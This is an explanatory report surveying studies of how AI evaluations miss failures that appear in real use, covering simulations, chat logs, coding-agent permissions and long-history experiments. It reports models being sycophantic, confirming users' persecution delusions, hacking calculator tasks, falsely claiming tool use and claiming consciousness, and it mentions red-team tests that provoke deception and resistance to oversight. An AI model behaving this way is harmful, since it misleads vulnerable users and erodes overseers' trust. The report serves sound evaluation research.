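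However, the six groups of tests were coding tasks, exam questions and artificial scenarios for studying misaligned behaviour, and none was a collection of hostile chat messages. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests use real users' messages and do not have this problem. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that models can recognise artificial scenarios, but much weaker evidence about adversarial prompts in general.

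### One reply at a time

Deployment Simulation regenerates one reply per conversation. The preserved part may include many earlier turns, so the method can catch some failures caused by context accumulated within a session. But the older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the method can't catch failures that develop over several of the new model's replies, such as flattery that increases a little at every turn as people respond by asking for more.

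The researchers also remove account identifiers to protect privacy, so they can't follow one person across sessions and would miss a change like the one in Marta's answers.

An average over all messages can also hide failures that occur only after long histories. Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 replies to the 1% of messages with the longest histories, and never elsewhere. Its overall rate is then one in 100,000. That is still detectable, since OpenAI puts the practical floor for detection at about one in 200,000 messages, but the failure would look rare and unimportant unless someone broke the figures down by history length.

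In early trials, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. This is evidence against the idea that tests must always simulate several turns. One new reply to a realistic opening may be enough for the 20 tracked categories. These are mostly behaviours that a judge can recognise in a single reply, such as a hateful passage or a false claim to have used a tool, and the judge labelled only the last reply.

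The trials can't show the same for failures that consist of a change over time, because none of the 20 categories describes one. A list with a category such as "gives a warmer answer than it gave a month ago" might produce a different result. Simulating more turns also requires a simulated user, and if that user behaves unlike a real person, the extra turns may add as much error as information.

Emotional reliance is the tracked category most closely related to prolonged use. It covers replies that encourage harmful dependency or an exclusive relationship with the model. The simulation underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4 by a factor of three. The published results don't link this error to the missing turns, and the general problem with realism could explain it. Still, this is one of the categories where a longer simulation seems most worth trying again.

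### WildChat, a public substitute for private logs

Only OpenAI can sample OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could use a public collection called WildChat instead. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats without their names. They knew that others would read the chats, which probably kept some sensitive subjects out.

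Sheahan and Carroll had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with OpenAI's private figures. Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data, but still informative. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rewritten replies also showed calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although people had written the messages more than a year before that model existed.

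Here too, some forecasts missed by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll had to allow an error of about elevenfold in either direction to cover 95% of the WildChat forecasts. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks than in the rest. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either, but hiding it from the judge made the average forecast only slightly worse.

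Outsiders can learn little about prolonged use from WildChat, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll ask for public collections that include long conversations, tools and repeated sessions.

They also made a comparison that complicates the case against adversarial testing. They collected replies to 10,000 WildChat conversations from 15 models by four companies and had an AI judge mark replies it considered misaligned. They then compared the resulting model ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial multi-turn conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

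One explanation is that some general quality of a model shapes its conduct both in ordinary chats and under pressure. Another is that Petri's overall score depends mostly on common faults, such as stating guesses as facts, and only slightly on the serious ones it was built to provoke. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. In both cases, either method might be enough to find out which of two models behaves better overall, but a developer who wants to know which faults will become more common after a launch needs more than a ranking.

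### Three kinds of tester, the same applications

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also compared different tests of the same systems, in a pilot called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The three tasks were describing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and planning trips.

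NIST (2025) used three kinds of test for each task. In model testing, an engineer sent a fixed list of questions. In red-teaming, NIST told testers to break the application's rules, for example by getting the application to reveal how a series ends. In field testing, it told testers to use the application until they had the information they needed. The field testers were close to cooperative users, but they were carrying out an assignment in a test environment, and the study did not track their use over weeks.

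NIST published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier. Expert annotators found more rule violations in the red-teamers' conversations than in the field testers' for all three, with scores of 3.9 against 3.4 for trip planning, 5.4 against 3.3 for television and 4.2 against 2.5 for meals. Superfluous content scored higher in field testing (about 7.4) than in red-teaming (about 4.7) for all three.

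This is the pattern one would expect if attackers find forbidden content and ordinary users find replies full of things they didn't ask for. But the scores for superfluous content are almost identical across three unrelated applications, so they may reflect the scoring procedure or the small number of judgements more than the applications. In the whole pilot, two annotators made just 65 annotations on the quality of content, and only 19 field testers took part, compared with 51 red-teamers. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, who helped to design the scoring, note in *Branching Out* (2025) that the scores came with no estimate of uncertainty, and they warn against using them to rank models.

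The most surprising result came from the fixed questions, on which the meal planner scored 6.3, far worse than with red-teamers (3.4) or field testers (2.8). The script was rather strange, with repeated requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, first for a vegetarian, later for someone with a nut allergy, and once "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the field testers may have overlooked faults that the experts noticed, that the model may perform badly on automated single questions, or that the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations.

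The television task gives weak evidence for the first explanation. Field testers reported no spoilers, but the experts found rule violations in their conversations. Someone who hasn't watched a series may not recognise a spoiler. However, the experts also counted the application's withholding of harmless information as a violation, so the two groups weren't measuring quite the same thing.

### Medical advice with and without real users

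The clearest evidence that a real user can change the result comes from a randomised experiment without attackers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each received a written description of a patient, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

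When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

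The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, depending on the model, because users often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. Users then had to choose among the model's suggestions, which averaged about two per conversation and were correct only a third of the time. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

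These failures appeared in single conversations, without weeks of use, even though both sides were trying to get the right answer. A test can therefore miss failures simply because it doesn't include a human user. The experiment was limited because participants were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more or less carefully. Today's models are also far stronger than those of 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether their users would do better too.

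The researchers checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. Scores on multiple-choice medical questions didn't predict it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The researchers then had a model play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also struggled with different scenarios than people did, so a developer couldn't correct the results by simply lowering the scores.

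## What conversation logs show at scale

The researchers in the medical experiment read 30 conversations closely. No developer can read millions of conversations a day that way, and the conversations often contain private information, so large log studies rely on summaries as well as AI judges.

### Searching logs without reading them

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of that name that Anthropic built for this purpose. For each conversation in a sample, a model answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done, under instructions to leave out anything private. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together, and groups neighbouring answers into clusters. A model then reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary. Clio sorts the thousands of clusters under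 a few dozen broad headings for an analyst to browse.

Clio discards any cluster that contains too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes summaries that still contain private details. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study, examines how private information might be extracted from such summaries.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But sorting by topic is fairly easy, and the 94% figure doesn't show whether Clio can do the much harder task of recognizing that an answer about tenancy law is wrong.

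Clustering can find failures that nobody has defined in advance. Clio once grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and found a coordinated spam operation. Anthropic also compared the output of its existing safety filters with a model's ratings of how worrying each cluster was. The comparison showed that the filters flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

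For safety investigations like these, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. In ordinary research the privacy rules stay on, so a failure that happened to four people would disappear along with its cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is unsuited to finding rare events and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

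Later studies mostly start with a narrower question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI judge labelled Claude sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was also more common when users pushed back against Claude's first answer. Anthropic built training exercises from the ways people had pushed back, then tested its new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't credit the exercises with the whole improvement.

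The human checks in such studies are usually small. In the guidance study, staff verified some of the judge's labels on conversations that users had chosen to share. A better check compares the labels with a record that no model wrote, but most of the failures in this report leave no such record. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that a model labelled as creating or changing code.

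### Failures that nobody complains about

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how many failures a developer would find by waiting for users to object. They used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. From the English conversations, they removed immediate refusals, jailbreak attempts and explicit material, then drew 100,000 of the rest at random. The resulting sample was mostly cooperative use.

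An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 12% of those, the failure was visible because the user corrected the model, complained or repeated the request. In 79%, the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The other 9% were mixed, with the user catching one problem and missing another.

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight patterns, which they call archetypes. One conversation can fit several. In the most common, the walkaway, the user stops replying with the original goal unmet. Next is the silent mismatch, where the model competently answers a question the user didn't quite ask and neither notices. In the confidence trap, the model states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it.

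Four other archetypes appear mostly in longer conversations. The model may drift away from the original request, or keep producing nearly the same output despite repeated corrections (the death spiral). It may contradict what it said earlier without acknowledging the change, or partly recover from a mistake but leave the job unfinished. The eighth archetype covers failures that fit none of the others, and only ten conversations fell into it.

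#### How the labelling worked

In the first stage, three models tagged each conversation turn by turn, using a fixed list of 50 signals about the AI's behaviour (such as a factual error) and 13 about the user's (such as frustration). In the second stage, the judge made its decisions without reading the conversations, using only a short report of which signals the three models had found and whether they agreed.

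Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it made the judges agree more often. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 decided from the raw conversations whether there was a failure and whether it was visible, they agreed 86% of the time. With the reports, they agreed 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two judges always agree, rose from 0.62 to 0.84.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges who read the same short report will naturally agree more than two who each read a long transcript, and they can both repeat a mistake in the report. Agreement on the underlying signals was much lower, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.55 for missing the user's intent. The published figures also compare models only with other models. The two researchers read many conversations while developing the categories, but they don't report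 how often the final labels matched a person's.

#### Is it really 79%?

The invisible share of failures depends heavily on conversation length. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message (the failure rate is also 63%, by coincidence). A user can't object to a reply without sending another message, so a failure in a one-turn conversation is invisible almost by definition. Among conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share falls to 50%.

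The walkaway label is particularly unreliable. The judge's instructions describe an unresolved goal, a last reply that doesn't fully meet the need, and no further message from the user. But every conversation ends with no further message, and few people tell a chatbot that they got what they wanted, so the label depends on the judge's opinion that the reply fell short. A user who wanted three rough ideas for a birthday present, got them and left could look much like one who gave up.

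Anthropic's study of coding sessions uses a stricter test, counting a session as abandoned only if there was evidence of trouble, the judge found that the user hadn't even partly succeeded, and nobody had written any code. By that test, 19% of troubled sessions by apparent novices were abandoned, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The same test can't be applied to a chat about, say, a birthday present, because there are no lines of code to count.

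The models in WildChat are also old. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the messages from 2,000 of the one-turn conversations. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority were still invisible. The fall is large enough to be convincing, although Opus 4.6 was now judging its own replies and those of the other new models, and may overlook mistakes that it would make itself. The high share of invisible failures is much less informative, because no user saw the new replies or had a chance to object to them.

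Some faults became more common in the rerun. The judges found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of its replies, compared with 17.2% of the original replies. They also tagged 3.5% of its replies as malfunctions, up from 1.5%.

So neither the 63% nor the 79% is a good estimate for a current model. The 50% figure is more useful because it comes from conversations in which users had at least one chance to object. Even in those conversations, a developer who relied on complaints would have missed half of the failing ones, and the half they caught would have been unrepresentative. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can run the code and see it break, while the silent mismatch was closely associated with creative writing.

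### When the user's mood gets worse

People often show that something is wrong without saying so. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened during the conversation. The judges then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it and grouped the problems they found. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec.

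It helps an investigator to know that flagged conversations are twice as likely to contain a breach, but Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates. If 1% of other conversations contained a breach, 2% of the flagged ones would, and the other 98% would be false alarms. People also get upset for reasons unrelated to the model. The second step, in which a judge looks for something the model did wrong, is therefore necessary.

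In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request didn't make clear whether the macro should clear cells in particular columns or remove whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and wrote the code without asking or suggesting a backup. The user ran it, then reported, surprised and annoyed, that it had deleted all their data.

A tester could have criticised ChatGPT in advance for not asking which reading the user meant. But only the user knew which was right, and they discovered that ChatGPT had chosen the other one only when they ran the code. Sheahan notes that the problem would be difficult to detect without this feedback, which reached the log because the user returned to the same conversation. If they had closed the window and retyped the data instead, the log would have ended with a macro that appeared to work.

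The search also found a failure that built up over several turns. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to take the obvious next step instead of taking it, though any one of those offers would have been harmless.

More capable judges did better. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms than two older OpenAI models. But the search starts from unhappy users, so even a better judge can miss failures that please the user. Someone who asks a model to confirm that their colleagues are plotting against them may feel vindicated and relieved when it does, just as Marta was pleased on day 30.

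One of Sheahan's cases shows that detection can depend on luck. A user had ChatGPT polish messages begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search flagged the conversation because the judge took the distress described in the messages as a sign of the user's own mood. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The search might have missed a scammer who wrote cheerful messages.

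### Harmful replies that users like

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for what they call disempowerment, whether or not users were unhappy. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have this effect.

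The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and the researchers used Clio's methods to cluster and summarise what it found. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

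| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Of beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Of value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the model | 1 in 2,100 |
| Of actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, the largest category of use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

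In the belief cases, Claude rarely invented things outright. More often, it agreed too readily with what the user already thought. In one cluster, users described being watched or persecuted in conversations of 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users built larger theories on each confirmation. Most of the belief clusters escalated like this as conversations went on, while the clusters about values and actions were mostly stable.

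This escalation looks like an accumulated-context failure, but the study can't establish this. Claude may have become more agreeable as the conversation grew, or it may have been equally agreeable throughout while the users brought it stranger claims. To find out, someone would have to put the later claims to Claude in a fresh session.

#### From potential to harm

A conversation with disempowerment potential may do no harm. For example, someone who has Claude write a difficult message to their sister may be glad they sent it. The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they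 later regretted.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret a message may never come back to tell Claude. That is reasonable, but the judge's errors could also inflate the figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nothing had happened. In a validation test, over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that still allows it to rate a mild case as moderate. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

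Their definitions are also hard to apply to the data. Severe distortion of actions means handing over many decisions in different areas of life, but the judge rated one conversation at a time. A person who asked about their job, their marriage and their savings in separate conversations might get three mild ratings.

#### What users thought of these conversations

The researchers also examined user ratings in another sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this was true for all three kinds of distortion.

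Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have taken on a false belief. Someone who doesn't know a belief is false has no reason to be dissatisfied with the model that encouraged it, so searching for complaints or worsening moods is unlikely to find these users.

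Training models to earn high ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the preference model wasn't encouraging them but did little to prevent them.

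#### A rise that is hard to explain

The rated conversations covered late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, the rise took several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared more suddenly. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so the shift in topics can't fully explain the increase.

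The people giving ratings may have changed too. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to mark with a thumbs-down, so emotional conversations make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common in real use. The researchers can't separate these explanations. Their data show a rise among rated conversations but don't establish one across Claude use generally.

### Growing trust in coding agents

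Logs from programming tools are better for studying how users change, because they record what people do as well as what they type. Claude Code is an agent, a model that can use tools to take actions such as editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Its original default mode required the user's permission before each action. Users could also let it proceed without approval, and they could interrupt it at any time.

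Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

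Anthropic's interpretation is that people change how they supervise, from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If they had just stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less often. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct Claude or supply missing technical information. In another 7%, users had already received enough help to continue alone, so stopping Claude mid-task doesn't necessarily indicate a failure.

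Anthropic mentions several other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention however closely people are watching. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. There is also a selection effect. The data cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These people may have been more trusting from the start than those who tried the tool and left.

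Newer figures are less reassuring about how well people check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A 97% approval rate would be sensible if 97% of the actions were safe, so the logs alone can't establish whether people are reading the requests.

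Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command (which would never run). Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is fairly strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands without reading them properly. The decline over a session suggests a user-change failure, but the published account doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized for each tester. The testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would bear the consequences of a mistake. And Anthropic published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

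That change took effect for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. It may well make people safer, since the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. But it makes approval rates an unreliable measure of trust, because much of what later logs record will reflect the new default.

### What the logs leave out

Even with coding logs, Anthropic can count the lines of code written in a session but can't tell whether anybody used them afterwards. Logs of personal advice leave out more. In Anthropic's study of guidance, 22% of people mentioned that they had also turned to friends, family, professionals or other sources. The transcripts don't show how many of the others had done so without mentioning it, whether Claude changed anybody's mind, or whom people would have asked if Claude hadn't been there.

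Logs can show change between sessions only if the developer tracks accounts over time. Anthropic does this for Claude Code, so it could compare someone's tenth session with their 750th. It can't reliably do this for requests that come through other companies' software. In the disempowerment study, privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single chats, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. Anthropic now says that studying disempowerment across a user's conversations could help it build safeguards against sustained patterns, but analysing months of someone's conversations would raise the privacy objection again.

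Linking accounts still wouldn't reveal causes. Suppose the linked records showed that people who talk to a model every day become more dependent on its advice. The model might be making them dependent, or people whose lives are getting harder might be turning to it more often. Both would produce the same logs, so researchers would need a comparison group, preferably randomly assigned, to tell them apart.

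## Tests that give models weeks of real or simulated history

Experiments can show what a model would have replied without the earlier conversation, which logs can't. Researchers ask the same model the same question several times, both with weeks of conversation and with none, and any consistent difference in the replies comes from the history. This separates the model's part in a long relationship from the user's.

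### The same advice with and without two weeks of chat

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with real histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For about two weeks, 38 students at US colleges sent a study chatbot whatever text questions they would normally have asked an AI model. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. On average, each student sent 90 queries and built up a history of 34,416 tokens, or roughly 86 pages.

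The test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers judge whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose ten posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong. They rewrote each post as something any student might plausibly ask, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models then answered. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. An AI judge labelled the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of three human readers on 81.5% of a sample.

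Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that conversation. The changes below are the researchers' estimates, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
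| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In fresh sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models. Adding its estimated 45-point increase in sycophancy puts it well above GPT-5.1, so a developer or customer who compared the two only in new accounts would have picked the more sycophantic model for long-term use.

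Surprisingly, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it summarised. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the conversation did not. Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also used the researchers' own simple memory system, because companies don't let outsiders test their memory features directly.

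The researchers also gave the models machine-written conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student. These raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Much of the effect of a real conversation may therefore come from its length. The researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' histories for Llama 4 Scout because it produced nonsense with them, so its figures are less reliable.

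GPT-5.1 was the newest of the five models, and its result suggests that developers can avoid this failure. But the study covers only one kind of advice, the conflicts weren't the students' own, and all five models read a history that GPT-4.1 Mini had helped write.

#### When a model can tell how someone votes

The researchers separately tested for what they call perspective sycophancy, in which a model slants an explanation towards the user's views without openly agreeing with them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each described a policy the US government could adopt on subjects such as abortion, immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation in context. The student then rated from 1 to 4 how closely each answer matched their own politics.

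Having the conversation made no significant difference on average, but it did when it had revealed the student's politics. Each model also guessed the student's political views, and the student rated the guess's accuracy. When the student rated the guess very accurate, the explanations moved towards the student's views by a quarter to half a point more than when the model had declined to guess.

A tester who loads an arbitrary history into a model might therefore detect the extra flattery but miss the political slant, which appears only when the history contains clues to the user's politics. The slant is also less clearly a failure. An explanation can match someone's politics and still be accurate, and the researchers accept that how much mirroring is excessive depends on one's values.

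### Stored notes with the memory switched off

For *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote the memories themselves. Each of the 200 sycophancy tests pairs a list of notes about an invented user with a question that deserves a neutral answer. The notes include a belief or self-description that could sway the reply. In a hypothetical example, a note says that the user considers university a waste of money, and the question is whether degrees raise earnings.

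The median failure rate across 18 models was almost 98%, but this is a poor guide to ordinary use. The test is essentially red-teaming with a memory profile, because software searched for combinations of notes and questions that made other models fail and kept those. The researchers also sampled three replies to each question and counted a failure if any was bad. GPT-5.2, the best model, failed 59% of the tests by that rule but 36% when it gave only one reply.

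The controls are more informative. With the memory switched off, five of the models still failed about 30% of the tests on average. That figure may be too high, because the AI judge could see the notes and may have marked replies as sycophantic when they matched the notes by coincidence. In another control, the researchers paired each of 50 questions with notes from a different, randomly chosen test. Failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. These large drops are good evidence that the content of the notes caused most of the failures.

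Another 200 tests checked whether notes from one part of a user's life affected answers where they didn't belong. The median failure rate was 53%, and the worst combination was notes about education affecting answers about health.

Developers can't fix sycophancy simply by withholding notes. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the notes that closely matched the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%.

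When the researchers also placed some of the questions at the end of simulated conversations of three to five turns, failure rates stayed close to those for a single question. A tester may therefore be able to find this kind of failure without weeks of conversation, as long as the model has the notes that weeks of use would leave behind.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

History can also make a model perform worse, even when it covers much less than two weeks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 tasks into pieces, where models usually receive the complete instruction at once. In one school maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks how long Jay will need to get ready for the snowball fight, then gives one fact per message. A model that answers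 before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Performance fell by an average of 39% when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages instead of complete in one. When a model received all the pieces in a single message, it kept about 95% of its original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

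Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's best attempts at a task became only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it. In a smaller test of two models, the problem appeared even when the instruction was split into only two pieces. Repeating all the facts at the end raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored with complete instructions.

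Nobody in these conversations is trying to make the model fail. People often leave out details and add them later, which can lead to errors that a standard test with a complete question can't detect.

Newer models still have the problem to varying degrees. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the loss varied by model and task. When they replayed the conversations with the model's earlier replies all replaced by "Acknowledged", scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

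Some effects were larger than that small average. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of these conversations would have gone better on a second try anyway, but in a check with one model, replacing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation. A few bad replies seem to cause much of the harm, so deleting the whole history would remove more than necessary.

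Developers may be able to fix the problem through training. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75–100% of the lost performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that could look up documents and found at least one that kept nearly all of its performance when a question was spread over a conversation.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions that patients actually asked. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of history than the experiments that hold the task fixed.

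### A conversation that becomes delusional

The damage can be more serious when the history contains false beliefs. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with one 116-turn conversation. A researcher had played Lee, an isolated and depressed man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-5 wrote the replies, and by the end it had taken a name and claimed to be conscious.

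The five models then answered worrying messages from Lee, such as a plan to stop his psychiatric medication or cut off his family. The messages came with no history, the first 50 turns, or all 116 turns. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the conversation and 2.12 with all of it. It told Lee in a fresh session that it had no consciousness, but called itself "an emergent mind" when given the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history, and its rise from there was not statistically significant.

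By contrast, the protective scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant rose as the history grew. When they intervened, they often referred to the existing relationship, and they took responsibility for earlier replies that had encouraged Lee. A longer history contains more signs that something is wrong, as well as more pressure to go along with the user.

A test in a fresh session would therefore have caught Grok's behaviour but understated the danger of GPT-4o. It would also have missed some strengths of the two safer models, because history does not always make a model worse.

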